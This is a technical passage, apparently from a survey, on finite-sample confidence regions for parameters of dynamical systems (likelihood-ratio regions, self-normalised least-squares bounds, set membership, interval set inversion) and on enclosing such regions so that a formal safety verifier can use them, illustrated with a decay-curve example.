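For a two-dimensional Gaussian mean, the expected squared radius is about 3.1 times the classical one after 100 observations and 3.8 times after 1,000. The ratio grows in proportion to log t because the errors of all past predictions add up. At these sample sizes, a region guaranteed for all times is about as large as the region an even split gives for a single time.

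This construction handles feedback more easily than sign-perturbed sums. Each factor is conditioned on the past, so the controller may choose inputs based on earlier outputs, and the engineer needs neither instrumental variables nor regenerated histories. Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause (2023), in *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making*, prove coverage for data collected under such feedback. They also raise each factor to a power between 0 and 1, chosen before the observation arrives. A small power reduces the influence of early predictions, which are often poor and would otherwise enlarge the region permanently. The coverage guarantee holds for any model with a known likelihood, but they bound the region's size only for generalised linear models.

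The engineer must be able to calculate the density of each output given the past. This is easy if the previous state is measured exactly. If random disturbances act on a state that sensors measure with error, the density involves an integral over the hidden states, and this integral rarely has a closed form in nonlinear systems.

Other recent applications don't involve such dynamics. *Universal Inference for Incomplete Discrete Choice Models* (2025) applies cross-fitting to economic models of people's choices, and *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) tests whether a regression predicts the correct averages.

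### When the likelihood is wrong

The proof assumes that the data follow the model's distribution at the true parameter. Suppose the noise is Gaussian but its standard deviation is twice the assumed value. In a linear model with two parameters, the coverage of the ordinary 95% likelihood-ratio region then falls to 53%. The split region, with equally informative halves, still has about 92% coverage because it is larger. This is below the guaranteed 95%, and a larger error in the standard deviation would reduce it further.

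For least squares, the guarantee survives some errors in the noise distribution. The expected ratio at the true parameter is the product over D₀ of

E[exp(εᵢΔᵢ/σ² − Δᵢ²/(2σ²))].

Each factor is at most 1 if the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that E[exp(λεᵢ)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every number λ. This includes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most σ, and any noise with mean zero that always lies between −σ and σ. The engineer therefore needs only a large enough σ, not the exact distribution. Wasserman and colleagues propose a general way to make the region more robust by raising the likelihood ratio to a power η below 1. For Gaussian noise, this is equivalent to increasing σ² to σ²/η.

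Neither change helps if the curve is wrong. If the real quantity levels off at 0.05 instead of zero, no pair (A, k) reproduces it, and the natural target is the pair whose distribution is closest to the real one. Wasserman and colleagues prove that their region covers the closest distribution when the model is convex, meaning that every mixture of two distributions in the model also belongs to it. Their proof does not apply to the decay model, which is not convex.

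Park and colleagues use a coin to show how coverage can fail. The coin lands heads with probability very slightly above 1/2, but the model allows only 1/4 and 3/4, so 3/4 is marginally closer to the true probability. About half the time, D₁ favours 1/4. In about half of those cases, D₀ also strongly favours 1/4, and the region excludes 3/4. With many tosses, coverage is therefore about 75%, provided the bias towards heads is at most a small multiple of 1/n. If the bias stayed fixed as the number of tosses grew, D₁ would eventually favour 3/4 almost every time, and coverage would recover.

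The remedy is to test only whether the estimate fits the real distribution better than the candidate does. A candidate θ stays in the region unless the average log-likelihood ratio on D₀ exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/√n₀. The ordinary threshold for this average is log(1/δ)/n₀, which shrinks too fast to allow for random variation when the model is wrong. One version has a finite-sample guarantee but needs a known bound on how far each log-likelihood ratio can be from its mean, and no such bound exists under Gaussian noise. Another version estimates the variation from the data and is only approximately valid. For the coin, its coverage reaches the nominal level in the limit.

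The closest distribution can also be a poor target. Park and colleagues consider measurements that are almost always standard Gaussian but include an extremely rare, enormous outlier. The outlier can move the best-fitting mean arbitrarily far from zero even though most samples don't contain it. They recommend measuring closeness in other ways, such as the Hellinger distance, which rare outliers hardly affect. For these measures, their general tests guarantee only that the region contains some parameter whose distance from the real distribution is within a fixed factor of the smallest possible.

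For safety verification, covering the closest pair is not enough. If the real quantity levels off at 0.25, a decay curve can fit the readings up to t = 4 reasonably well and still predict a value below 0.2 at t = 6. A verifier could then prove the requirement for every pair in the region even though the real system violates it.

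## What guarantees follow from bounds on the size of the noise?

An engineer who knows a limit on the size of the noise, but not its exact distribution, can bound the error of the least-squares estimate or use set membership, which keeps every parameter value whose residuals respect the limit. If the model is linear in its parameters, both methods give regions that the engineer can calculate and that are valid at every sample size. If a parameter enters the model nonlinearly, as the decay rate k does, set membership still works, but the known bounds on the least-squares error depend on the true parameter or on prior knowledge of where it lies.

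### An error bound for linear parameters

Consider a model yᵢ = xᵢᵀθ* + εᵢ, where xᵢ is a vector of known inputs. Let V = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and s = Σ xᵢεᵢ. The least-squares error is θ̂ − θ* = V⁻¹s, so

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀV(θ̂ − θ*) = sᵀV⁻¹s.

For linear models with fixed inputs and Gaussian noise, this gives the exact chi-square ellipsoid. But in a control system, xᵢ often includes earlier outputs, so V depends on the same noise as s and the ellipsoid is no longer exact.

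A self-normalised bound limits sᵀV⁻¹s without requiring its distribution to be known. It is called self-normalised because it measures s relative to V, which is computed from the same data. Simpson, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2026) prove a version for models with several outputs in *Finite-sample bounds for multi-output system identification*. They assume that each noise value, given the past, has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with a known constant σ.

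For a single output, the proof follows the quantity

qₜ = √(det V̄ / det(V̄ + Vₜ)) · exp(sₜᵀ(V̄ + Vₜ)⁻¹sₜ / (2σ²)),

where Vₜ and sₜ use the data up to time t, and V̄ is any positive definite matrix chosen in advance. It starts at 1, and its expected next value is never above its current value. Ville's inequality, which also underlies the sequential likelihood-ratio region, therefore limits the probability that qₜ ever exceeds 1/δ to at most δ. For Gaussian noise, qₜ is a likelihood ratio averaged over a Gaussian prior, so the argument is closely related to the prior-averaging method described earlier.

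Taking logarithms and replacing V̄ + V by V gives the region

(θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) ≤ σ²(1 + ρ)[log det(I + V̄⁻¹V) + 2 log(1/δ)],

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of V⁻¹V̄. The engineer needs to know σ, and can calculate everything else from the data. If V is not invertible, the region is the whole parameter space.

When the inputs are fixed in advance, V is known, so the engineer may set V̄ = V. For two parameters and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is then 14.8σ². Choosing V̄ = V/5 lowers it to 11.5σ², about twice the chi-square threshold of 5.99σ². The larger region is valid for all sub-Gaussian noise with constant σ, whereas the chi-square threshold is exact only for Gaussian noise.

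A second version applies to regularised least squares, which adds a penalty (θ − μ)ᵀP(θ − μ) for moving away from a prior guess μ. It needs a known number c that bounds the square root of this penalty at the true parameter. The error bound is then

√(c² + σ²[log det(I + P⁻¹V) + 2 log(1/δ)]),

measured with P + V in place of V. Earlier work added c to the square root of the noise term, which makes the bound up to √2 times larger. In 10,000 simulations of a cubic curve with feedback, both bounds failed less often than δ, as the theory predicts, and the new one came closer to the permitted rate.

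### Several outputs and few parameters

The multi-output form matters when one parameter affects several measurements. Simpson and colleagues simulated a chain of five temperatures, each changing through heat exchange with its neighbour and the surrounding air. Two unknown coefficients govern the whole chain. The single-output bound cannot use this structure because it treats each temperature as a separate regression with its own parameters. The usual alternative estimates all 35 entries of the system's matrices as if they were unrelated.

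The new bound applies directly to the two coefficients. In the simulation, its guaranteed limit on the one-step prediction error was about a hundred times smaller than the limit for the 35-entry model. Most of this reduction comes from estimating fewer numbers, which also makes the actual error much smaller.

The noise in this example was uniform between −1 and 1. A general inequality for bounded noise gives σ = 1, but for the uniform distribution the smaller value 1/√3 is also valid, and using it shrinks the region's radius by 42%. The value of σ does not come from the data. If the engineer estimates it from the residuals and the estimate is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

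The model can be nonlinear in its state or inputs, but the bound does not cover the decay curve, which is nonlinear in the parameter k. It may seem possible to avoid the problem by writing the curve as a recursion, since each value is a = exp(−k/2) times the value half a time unit earlier, and this relation is linear in a. If random disturbances acted on the quantity itself and the sensor were perfect, the bound would apply. But the engineer's noise is in the readings, which gives

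yᵢ₊₁ = a yᵢ + (εᵢ₊₁ − aεᵢ).

The noise in brackets is correlated with yᵢ, because both contain εᵢ. It does not have mean zero given the past, so the proof fails.

### Nonlinear parameters

In a linear model, the noise affects the sum of squares only through s. In a nonlinear model, its effect is a different combination of the noise values at each candidate θ, and a proof has to bound all these combinations at once.

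*Parametric estimation. Finite sample theory* (Spokoiny, 2011) bounds the log-likelihood above and below by quadratic functions of θ within an ellipsoid around the true parameter θ*. This gives a finite-sample version of Wilks' theorem, which bounds the probability that the likelihood-ratio region misses θ* while the estimate lies inside the ellipsoid. A separate bound covers estimates outside the ellipsoid. The results also apply when the model is wrong, in which case θ* is the best-fitting parameter.

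Every error term is explicit, but the formulas use the unknown θ*. One of their constants, ω, limits how much the matrix of derivatives J changes within the ellipsoid. For Gaussian noise with known σ, it must satisfy

|(J(θ) − J(θ*))v| ≤ ω|J(θ*)v|

for every θ in the ellipsoid and every direction v. The theorem requires ω to be below 1/3. For the decay curve with A = 1 and k = 0.5, an ellipsoid large enough to contain the estimate in about 95% of data sets has an ω of at least 0.49. The theorem therefore gives no useful coverage bound for the eight readings. Repeating each reading several times would reduce ω, but the number of repetitions needed depends on the unknown amplitude.

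Spokoiny's later paper on nonlinear least squares, *Estimation and inference for Deep Neuronal Networks* (2025), treats the model's predictions as additional unknowns, so that the noise enters the problem linearly. It also assumes a "warm start", meaning that the user has a starting guess and an ellipsoid around it that contains θ*. The user can then calculate the smoothness constants over this ellipsoid. The theorem's more precise error formulas still use the Fisher information at θ*, which the user would also have to bound over the ellipsoid.

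The warm start must come from outside the data, as must the limits on A and k that would make the Fisher-information ellipsoid uniformly valid. The smoothness conditions are also demanding. If the engineer first projects the decay readings onto the tangent plane at the true parameters, the theorem applies at the 95% level only with at least about 190 repetitions of each reading.

Liu and Harchaoui (2023), in *Confidence Sets under Generalized Self-Concordance*, replace some of the unknown quantities with estimates. Their error bound depends on an effective dimension, which can be much smaller than the number of parameters, and they show how to estimate it from data and how accurate the estimate is. They require the loss function to be curved at its optimum, but the curvature can decrease away from it. Generalised self-concordance, a condition from convex optimisation, limits how quickly it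 does so. Their applications include generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, where the parameters enter through a linear combination. The decay curve's sum of squares is not convex, so their result does not apply to it directly.

### Why a convergence rate is not a region

Many theorems bound the estimation error by C/√n with high probability, for some constant C. As with the bootstrap's error rates, the engineer needs a number for C to use such a bound. With n = 100, a C of 1 gives a region of radius 0.1, and a C of 50 gives one of radius 5. Spokoiny writes that such results are usually uninformative for inference because their hidden constants can grow without limit as the number of parameters increases.

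Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, provide an example in which almost everything is explicit. They study systems of the form

xₜ₊₁ = Θφ(xₜ, uₜ) + wₜ,

where φ is a known list of nonlinear functions, uₜ is a random input and wₜ is bounded noise. Their least-squares bound has the form

(90κ/p)·√(D/(n s²)),

where κ describes the noise and D collects terms for the dimensions, δ and the size of φ. The numbers s and p describe how strongly the random inputs excite every direction of φ. The proof shows that both are positive but gives no formula for them, and they depend on the unknown Θ. Musavi and colleagues estimated them numerically to plot the bound for simulated systems, where they knew the truth.

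If the amplitude can be arbitrarily small, no computable limit on the decay-rate error |k̂ − k| can be finite for every data set. Such a limit would give an interval for k that is always finite, which Dufour's theorem rules out. Any finite constant must therefore depend on the true parameters or on prior limits for them.

### Sets of parameters consistent with the data

Set membership avoids these constants because it does not start from the error of an estimate. Suppose every noise value lies between −b and b. The consistent set contains every θ with

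|yᵢ − f(xᵢ, θ)| ≤ b for i = 1, …, n.

At θ* the residuals equal the noise, so θ* satisfies these inequalities whenever b is correct. The set then contains the true parameter in every data set, not just in 95% of them. This holds even if the noise is biased, correlated, or chosen by an adversary.

If b = 0.2 in the sign-flipping example, the decay curve must lie within 0.2 of each of the eight readings. The first reading, 0.84, limits the curve to between 0.64 and 1.04 at t = 0.5, and the fifth, 0.18, limits it to at most 0.38 at t = 2.5. Taking logarithms turns these limits into linear inequalities in log A and k, so the set is a polygon in those coordinates. The highest value of A exp(−6k) in the set is 0.153, at A = 0.73 and k = 0.26, so a verifier could prove the safety requirement. For most nonlinear models, the limits can't be made linear in this way, and the engineer needs methods such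 as interval computation to enclose the set.

The result depends heavily on b:

| Assumed bound b | Consistent set | Highest A exp(−6k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Empty | None |
| 0.12 | Not empty, but excludes the true pair | Below 0.2 |
| 0.20 | Contains the true pair | 0.153 |
| 0.273 | Contains the true pair | 0.306 |

With b = 0.10, the set is empty, so the bound or the model is wrong. The engineer has to check for this before running the verifier, because every safety property is trivially true for all members of an empty set. With b = 0.12, the set excludes the true pair, because the third noise value was −0.142. But other curves still pass through all eight bands, so the set is not empty and the engineer gets no warning.

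Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so no finite b is certain to bound it. With σ = 0.1, all eight noise values lie within ±0.2 in only 69% of data sets. Raising b to 0.273 gives exactly 95% coverage, but the set then contains unsafe pairs, so the proof fails.

### How fast does the consistent set shrink?

If n readings of a constant have uniform noise between −b and b, the consistent set runs from the largest reading minus b to the smallest reading plus b, and its average length is 4b/(n + 1). With 100 readings this is about 0.04b, compared with about 0.23b for the usual 95% interval around the mean. The set shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n because a single reading with noise close to b or −b excludes almost all values on one side of the true value.

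This advantage requires a tight bound. If the engineer assumes a bound 10% larger than the true one, the interval never becomes shorter than 0.2b.

Musavi and colleagues prove a similar rate for their nonlinear systems. The diameter of the consistent set shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, if the noise comes close enough to both of its limits often enough. Uniform and truncated Gaussian noise satisfy this condition. The functions in φ must be analytic, meaning that each equals a power series near every point, as polynomials, sines and exponentials do. Unless an analytic function is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of zero volume. Random inputs and noise with a continuous component therefore keep producing informative data. In simulations of a pendulum and a drone, the sets shrank at about the predicted rate.

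A counterexample shows why smoothness alone is not enough. Let g(x) = exp(−1/x²) for positive x and zero otherwise, which is infinitely differentiable but not analytic at zero. In the system

xₜ₊₁ = a g(xₜ − 4) + b uₜ + wₜ,

with b = 1, inputs between −2 and 2, and noise between −1 and 1, a state that starts at zero never exceeds 3. The term containing a is always zero, so no amount of data narrows down a. The consistent set still contains the true a, because the failure affects only the set's size. The numbers s and p play the same limited role here. They appear in the proof of the rate, but the engineer does not need them to calculate the set.

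In models that are linear in their parameters, each reading adds two linear inequalities per output, and the set of parameters consistent with the data is a polyhedron. Because the number of inequalities grows with the data, Li, Shi and Shi (2025), in *Online Coreset Selection for Learning Dynamic Systems*, keep a new data point only if it shrinks the set enough. Discarding a data point can only enlarge the set, so the set still contains the true parameters. They prove that the volume of the set tends to zero if the data remain informative and the noise bound is tight. If the bound is loose, they give an upper limit on the distance between the reduced set and the set from all the data.

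### Set membership with unbounded noise

Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bounded Noise*, replace the limit on each noise value with a limit on all of them together. They study systems

xₜ₊₁ = θ*zₜ + wₜ, with zₜ = φ(xₜ, uₜ),

where θ* is an unknown matrix and φ is a known function that may be nonlinear. The noise vectors have d components, are independent and sub-Gaussian, and after rescaling have variance 1 in every direction.

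Let the matrix W contain the n noise vectors as its columns. Its largest singular value divided by √n is the highest root-mean-square noise in any direction. For large n this is close to 1, and a result from random matrix theory bounds the difference. With probability at least 1 − δ,

σ_max(W)/√n ≤ 1 + κ/√n.

For Gaussian noise, κ = √d + √(2 log(2/δ)). With δ = 0.05, this is 3.72 for one state variable and 4.13 for two. For two state variables, the limit on the normalised noise is therefore 1.41 after 100 observations and 1.04 after 10,000. For other sub-Gaussian noise, κ contains two constants that depend on the distribution, and tight values for them are often unavailable. Brändle and colleagues suggest estimating them by simulation if the user can generate noise samples.

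Now put the states x₁ to xₙ into a matrix X and the vectors z₀ to zₙ₋₁ into a matrix Z, so that X = θ*Z + W. The region contains every θ whose residual matrix X − θZ satisfies the same limit as W:

(1/n)(X − θZ)(X − θZ)ᵀ ⪯ (1 + κ/√n)² I.

The symbol ⪯ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. At θ* the residual matrix is W, so the coverage is at least 1 − δ.

With one state variable, the inequality limits only the sum of squared residuals, so it gives a looser version of the chi-square region for the decay curve. This part of the argument does not require a model that is linear in its parameters, so the engineer could apply it to the eight readings. The limit would be S(θ) ≤ 0.43, compared with 0.155 for the exact chi-square threshold. The unsafe pair A = 0.7, k = 0.2 has a sum of squares of 0.245, so it would stay in the looser region.

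### Use in robust control

Linearity in the parameters becomes important when the engineer uses the region to design a controller. Multiplying out the residuals gives a quadratic matrix inequality in θ:

[θ I] Φ [θ I]ᵀ ⪰ 0,

where Φ has the blocks

[−ZZᵀ/n, ZXᵀ/n; XZᵀ/n, (1 + κ/√n)²I − XXᵀ/n].

The size of Φ does not grow with the number of observations. Existing robust-control methods accept an inequality of this form and search for one controller that stabilises every system satisfying it. Any controller they find stabilises the real system if the region contains θ*.

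The disadvantage is that the region shrinks slowly. Completing the square centres it at the least-squares estimate. With one state variable, it becomes

(1/n)(θ − θ̂)ZZᵀ(θ − θ̂)ᵀ ≤ (1 + κ/√n)² − S(θ̂)/n.

As n grows, S(θ̂)/n approaches 1 and the right-hand side shrinks like 1/√n. Brändle and colleagues prove that the radius, its square root, shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), whereas the least-squares error shrinks like n^(−1/2). At these rates, halving the radius takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for halving the least-squares error. In a simulation with three parameters and up to ten million observations, the volume fell roughly like n^(−3/4), which suggests that the proved rate is close to the actual one.

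The table compares typical radii for one state variable, two parameters and δ = 0.05. It assumes Gaussian noise with variance 1 and two uncorrelated inputs with mean square 1. The self-normalised bound uses V̄ = 100·I.

| Observations | Chi-square ellipsoid | Self-normalised bound | Stochastic set membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.245 | 0.384 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.0245 | 0.039 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0049 | 0.086 |

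Brändle and colleagues compare their region with a chi-square region that applies only to linear dynamics. The bound of Simpson and colleagues also covers nonlinear φ and yields a matrix inequality that robust-control methods can use. At these sample sizes, their bound gives a much smaller region than stochastic set membership does, so region size is not a reason to prefer stochastic set membership.

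### When the assumed variance is wrong

The main advantage of stochastic set membership is that it can reveal an incorrect noise variance. If the assumed variance is 1 but the true variance is 0.81, the right-hand side of the centred inequality tends to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 instead of zero. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the region's radius in the example above stays near 0.44 instead of shrinking to zero.

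If the true variance is 1.21, the right-hand side eventually becomes negative and no θ satisfies the inequality. With one state variable, this typically happens after about 1,400 observations. The set could also exclude the true parameter without being empty, if the limit fell between S(θ̂) and S(θ*). With two parameters, S(θ̂) and S(θ*) differ by only about two noise variances on average, while both fluctuate by about 50 between data sets. The probability that the set excludes the true parameter without being empty is therefore only about 1.5% at about 1,400 observations.

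Brändle and colleagues tested this on a simulated oscillator with two state variables. When the noise had the assumed standard deviation of 1, the controllers designed from their region approached the best controller for the true system, though more slowly than those designed from the smaller chi-square region. When the standard deviation was 1.1, their region eventually became empty, which showed that the assumption was wrong. The chi-square region showed no sign of the error, and its coverage fell only from 95% to 93%. A larger error would reduce its coverage further, also without any sign in the region.

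## How is a region turned into a set that a verifier can use?

Many regions with a finite-sample guarantee are defined by a test that accepts or rejects one candidate parameter value at a time, but a verifier needs a description of the whole set. This is usually a box, an ellipsoid, a polytope (a shape with flat faces) or a zonotope (a polytope formed by adding line segments). Sign-perturbed regions need not be convex, and *Perturbed Datasets Methods for Hypothesis Testing and Structure of Corresponding Confidence Sets* (2014) shows that they can have separate pieces in linear dynamical systems.

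The solution is an outer enclosure, a simpler set E that provably contains the whole region C. Then

P(θ* ∈ E) ≥ P(θ* ∈ C) ≥ 1 − δ,

so the enclosure keeps the guarantee, although its extra size can make a safety proof fail. If E leaves out any part of C, this argument no longer applies.

### What grids and contours leave out

The simplest approach is to test a grid of candidates. For the eight readings in the sign-flipping example, the region S(θ) ≤ 0.155 is exact for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. A grid with spacing 0.25 in both A and k has six pairs in this region. The highest value of A exp(−6k) among them is 0.062, at A = 1.25 and k = 0.5. But the region also contains pairs between the grid points that give slower decay, with values up to 0.142. If the safety limit were 0.1, a verifier that checked only the six grid pairs would wrongly declare the whole region safe.

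A finer grid still leaves gaps, though smaller ones. Kieffer and Walter (2014) write in *Guaranteed characterization of exact non-asymptotic confidence regions* that gridding provides no guarantee and is practical only in low dimensions.

Contour tracing follows the boundary instead. Arutjunjan and colleagues search along a line from the best fit until they reach the likelihood threshold, then solve a differential equation that keeps the likelihood constant. For the decay curve, the equation is

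dA/ds = ∂S/∂k, dk/ds = −∂S/∂A,

where s measures progress along the contour. The path is always perpendicular to the gradient of S, so S does not change. This takes far fewer likelihood evaluations than a grid, but it traces only the piece of the boundary where it starts.

A confidence region can lose coverage if only one of its pieces is kept. For example, in a model of a substance moving between two compartments, exchanging two of the rates leaves the predicted curve unchanged, so the pairs (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1) fit any data equally well. A likelihood region for these rates therefore has two mirror-image pieces when the data are informative. If the region has 90% coverage and the fitting software is equally likely to find either best fit, keeping only the piece around the fit it finds reduces the coverage to 45%.

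Even when the region is in one piece, the solver returns a finite list of approximate boundary points. Joining them with straight lines cuts off any part of the region that bulges outwards.

### Testing a whole box at once

Interval analysis closes these gaps by calculating with ranges of numbers. For example, [3, 6] − [2, 8] = [−5, 4], because the difference is smallest at 3 − 8 and largest at 6 − 2. An inclusion function takes a box of parameters and returns an interval that contains every value of a function on that box. The software rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so the interval still contains every value despite rounding errors.

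The computed interval is often wider than the function's true range. *Guaranteed Nonlinear Estimation via Interval Analysis* (Jaulin and Kieffer, 2014) gives the example of x(x + 1) for x between −1 and 1. Multiplying the intervals [−1, 1] and [0, 2] gives [−2, 2], because the calculation treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. Rewriting the function as (x + ½)² − ¼, so that x occurs only once, gives the exact range from −0.25 to 2.

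Jaulin and Walter (1993) applied these tools to parameter estimation. Their approach, known as set inversion, starts from a search box and repeats the following steps:

1. Calculate an interval for the test statistic over the box.
2. If every value in the interval fails the test, discard the box.
3. If every value passes, mark the box as inside the region.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in half and test each half, unless it is already smaller than a chosen precision.

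The boxes marked as inside form an inner approximation of the region. Adding the small undecided boxes gives an outer enclosure of the part of the region within the search box.

For the decay curve, the range of A exp(−kt) over a box runs from its value at the lowest A and highest k to its value at the highest A and lowest k. The distance from each reading to this range gives a lower bound on its squared residual, and adding the eight bounds gives a lower bound on S. Starting with A and k between 0 and 2, the first two rounds of splitting give:

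| Round | Range of A | Range of k | Lower bound on S | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 | Split k |
| After first split | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 | Split A |
| After first split | 0 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0.068 | Split A |
| After second split | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | Split again |
| After second split | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 | Split again |
| After second split | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0.353 | Discard |
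| After second split | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0.068 | Split again |

Every parameter pair in the discarded box gives a curve that is too low. The box's lower bound of 0.353 exceeds 0.155, so two splits rule out a quarter of the search area without testing any individual pair.

Small boxes can also be accepted as a whole. For A between 1 and 1.05 and k between 0.5 and 0.55, the interval calculation puts S between 0.029 and 0.087, so every pair in the box belongs to the region. S actually ranges only from about 0.051 to 0.060 in this box. The calculated interval is wider because the calculation allows a different A and k at each reading.

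The search box must not cut off part of the region unless the engineer knows that the true pair lies inside the box. Here, the engineer can describe each curve by its value B at the first reading and the factor exp(−k/2) between consecutive readings. The factor stays between 0 and 1 however large k is. The first residual cannot exceed √0.155 in magnitude, so B must lie between 0.44 and 1.24. These limits form a finite search box that covers every decay curve in the region.

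### One box or several

A single box is the easiest input for many verifiers, but it ignores the correlation between the parameters. The smallest box around the decay region spans about 0.68 to 1.81 in A and 0.279 to 1.07 in k. It includes the pair A = 1.81, k = 0.279, which fits the data badly and gives a value of 0.34 at time 6. The safety proof therefore fails, although no pair in the region gives a value above 0.142 at that time.

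Cutting the region at k = 0.38 and enclosing each part separately is enough to fix this:

| Range of A | Range of k | Highest A exp(−6k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 to 1.05 | 0.279 to 0.38 | 0.197 |
| 0.69 to 1.81 | 0.38 to 1.07 | 0.185 |

Both values are below 0.2, so the verifier can prove the requirement for each box and therefore for the whole region. If a verifier accepts only an ellipsoid, the engineer can use one that contains every box's corners. Because an ellipsoid is convex, it also contains the boxes themselves, but it may include unsafe pairs between the boxes.

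### Enclosing perturbation regions

The same method works for regions defined by counting. For a sign-dominant correlation region, interval arithmetic classifies each sum as certainly positive, certainly negative or undecided over a box. The box is inside the region if at least q sums are certainly positive and at least q are certainly negative, and outside if fewer than q could be positive or fewer than q could be negative. For sign-perturbed sums, the program counts how many perturbed statistics exceed the original one throughout the box.

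In *Guaranteed characterization of exact non-asymptotic confidence regions in nonlinear parameter estimation*, Kieffer and Walter (2013) applied this to a decay curve with A = 2 and k = 0.2. They simulated 64 readings with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, searched values of A and k from 0 to 5, and stopped splitting boxes at a width of 0.005. This gave inner and outer approximations of a 90% correlation region. For the two-compartment model, with a minimum width of 0.001, the method found both mirror-image pieces without needing the number of pieces as an input.

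They also used contractors, which shrink a box without losing any part of the region. For each sum, a contractor uses bounds on the derivatives to cut away parts of the box where the sum cannot be positive. Every point in the region must lie in at least q of the shrunken boxes, so the program can replace the original box with the smallest box containing all points that lie in at least q of them. It then does the same for negative sums. For the decay curve, the contractors helped only with small boxes close to the region, because the bounds over large boxes were too loose.

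*Guaranteed confidence region characterization for source localization using LSCR* (Han, Lambert and Kieffer, 2016) uses correlation regions to locate radio transmitters in a square 20 metres wide. Five receivers each measured a transmitter's signal strength ten times. The paper plots enclosure area against computing time on a scale from 0.1 to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours). The experiments had at most three unknown parameters: the transmitter's two coordinates and either its power or the rate at which the signal weakens with distance. The paper leaves the case where all four are unknown to future work.

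### Cost and the number of parameters

With 100 grid points for each parameter, the number of candidates grows as 100ᵖ. Set inversion can discard or accept large boxes, but it still needs small ones along the boundary. The table counts the boundary boxes for a cube-shaped region that is 100 small boxes wide:

| Parameters | Points in a full grid | Boxes along the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 396 |
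| 3 | 1 million | 58,808 |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 114 billion |

Each box also requires many calculations. *Guaranteed characterization of exact non-asymptotic confidence regions in parameter estimation* (Kieffer, 2017) includes a three-parameter example with 1,024 observations and 255 statistics, so a direct evaluation sums about 261,000 terms for every box. Nicola and Jaulin report that interval methods for a related problem, enclosing Bayesian credible regions, typically handle fewer than three parameters and fewer than ten measurements.

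Linear models allow more parameters because the sums have a simple form that reduces overestimation. Kieffer enclosed 95% sign-perturbed regions for models with 20 parameters, starting from a range of −10,000 to 10,000 for each parameter. With so many parameters, the method gave only outer approximations. Their greatest width shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations, n, rose from 512 to 8,192.

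### Ellipsoids from convex optimisation

For linear regression, Csáji, Campi and Weyer avoid splitting the parameter space altogether. The original statistic T₀(θ) is then a quadratic function that is zero at the least-squares estimate, and each perturbed statistic Tⱼ(θ) is quadratic too. For each perturbation, they calculate

γⱼ = the largest T₀(θ) for which T₀(θ) ≤ Tⱼ(θ).

For any θ in the region, at least q perturbed statistics are no smaller than T₀(θ). Therefore T₀(θ) is at most γⱼ for at least q perturbations, so it cannot exceed γ, the q-th largest γⱼ. The whole region thus lies inside the ellipsoid T₀(θ) ≤ γ, which has the same centre and orientation as the standard asymptotic ellipsoid and differs only in size.

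Finding γⱼ is a nonconvex problem, but because both functions are quadratic, it can be rewritten as an equivalent convex problem called a semidefinite program. Software can solve this reliably without getting stuck at a local optimum. With m = 100, the engineer solves 99 such programs instead of testing an exponentially growing number of boxes. The programs can still become large, as *Non-Asymptotic State-Space Identification of Closed-Loop Stochastic Linear Systems using Instrumental Variables* notes for state-space models.

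This construction does not work for the decay curve because the residuals are not linear in k, so the statistics are not quadratic. Replacing the curve with its tangent would make them quadratic, but the resulting ellipsoid might not contain the region.

### When the search misses the best fit

Several regions require the lowest sum of squares, and ordinary fitting software may return a local minimum instead. For the likelihood-ratio region, this error is safe. If the search stops at θ̃, the region becomes

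S(θ) ≤ S(θ̃) + σ²c.

Since S(θ̃) is never below the true minimum, this region contains the correct one. For the eight readings, the lowest sum of squares is 0.048, so the correct 95% threshold is 0.108. A search that starts at A = 1, k = 40 may stop immediately, because the curve is nearly zero at every reading and S barely changes with either parameter. The sum of squares there is 1.65, which raises the threshold to 1.71. The region then includes a flat line at zero, and therefore every decay rate, so it is useless even though it loses no coverage.

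In other methods, the same mistake can exclude the true parameter, as can happen with an ellipsoid centred on a local minimum. In a profile likelihood, a failed fit at one value of the rate k gives too high a sum of squares, so the method may exclude that value even if it belongs in the interval. In the global-fit-gap method, stopping a fit to perturbed data too early gives too small a gap. The real data then look more unusual than they are, and the method may wrongly reject the parameter being tested.

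As in a Monte Carlo test, the ranking stays fair if the software treats all data sets the same way. If an engineer fits the real data from 50 starting points but saves time by fitting each perturbed data set from only one, the real data's gap will tend to rank too high, and coverage could fall below 95%.

Verified global optimisation removes this uncertainty. In *Verified global optimization for estimating the parameters of nonlinear models*, Kieffer, Markót and colleagues use interval bounds to discard every box of parameter values whose lowest possible sum of squares exceeds the best value found so far. The remaining boxes contain every global minimiser and give a lower bound on the minimum sum of squares. Using this bound to compute the global-fit gaps for the perturbed data ensures that those gaps are never underestimated. The bound also shows how much an imperfect fit could have enlarged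 the likelihood-ratio region.

These calculations are difficult for least squares because every parameter occurs in every residual. Near the best fit, they subtract almost equal numbers, and the resulting intervals can be too wide by several orders of magnitude. Shortcuts can also invalidate the guarantee. In *An Interval Newton Method for Nonlinear Least Squares*, Kearfott tested a heuristic version of his method that could discard a box containing a stationary point of S, while his deterministic version always kept such points.

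The verifier's own calculation can fail in the same way. If it uses a local search to find the highest value of A exp(−6k) in the region, the result may be too low and the proof may be wrong. The verifier needs an upper bound over the whole enclosure, such as 0.197 and 0.185 for the two boxes above.

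## Which kinds of region can soundly feed a formal safety verifier?

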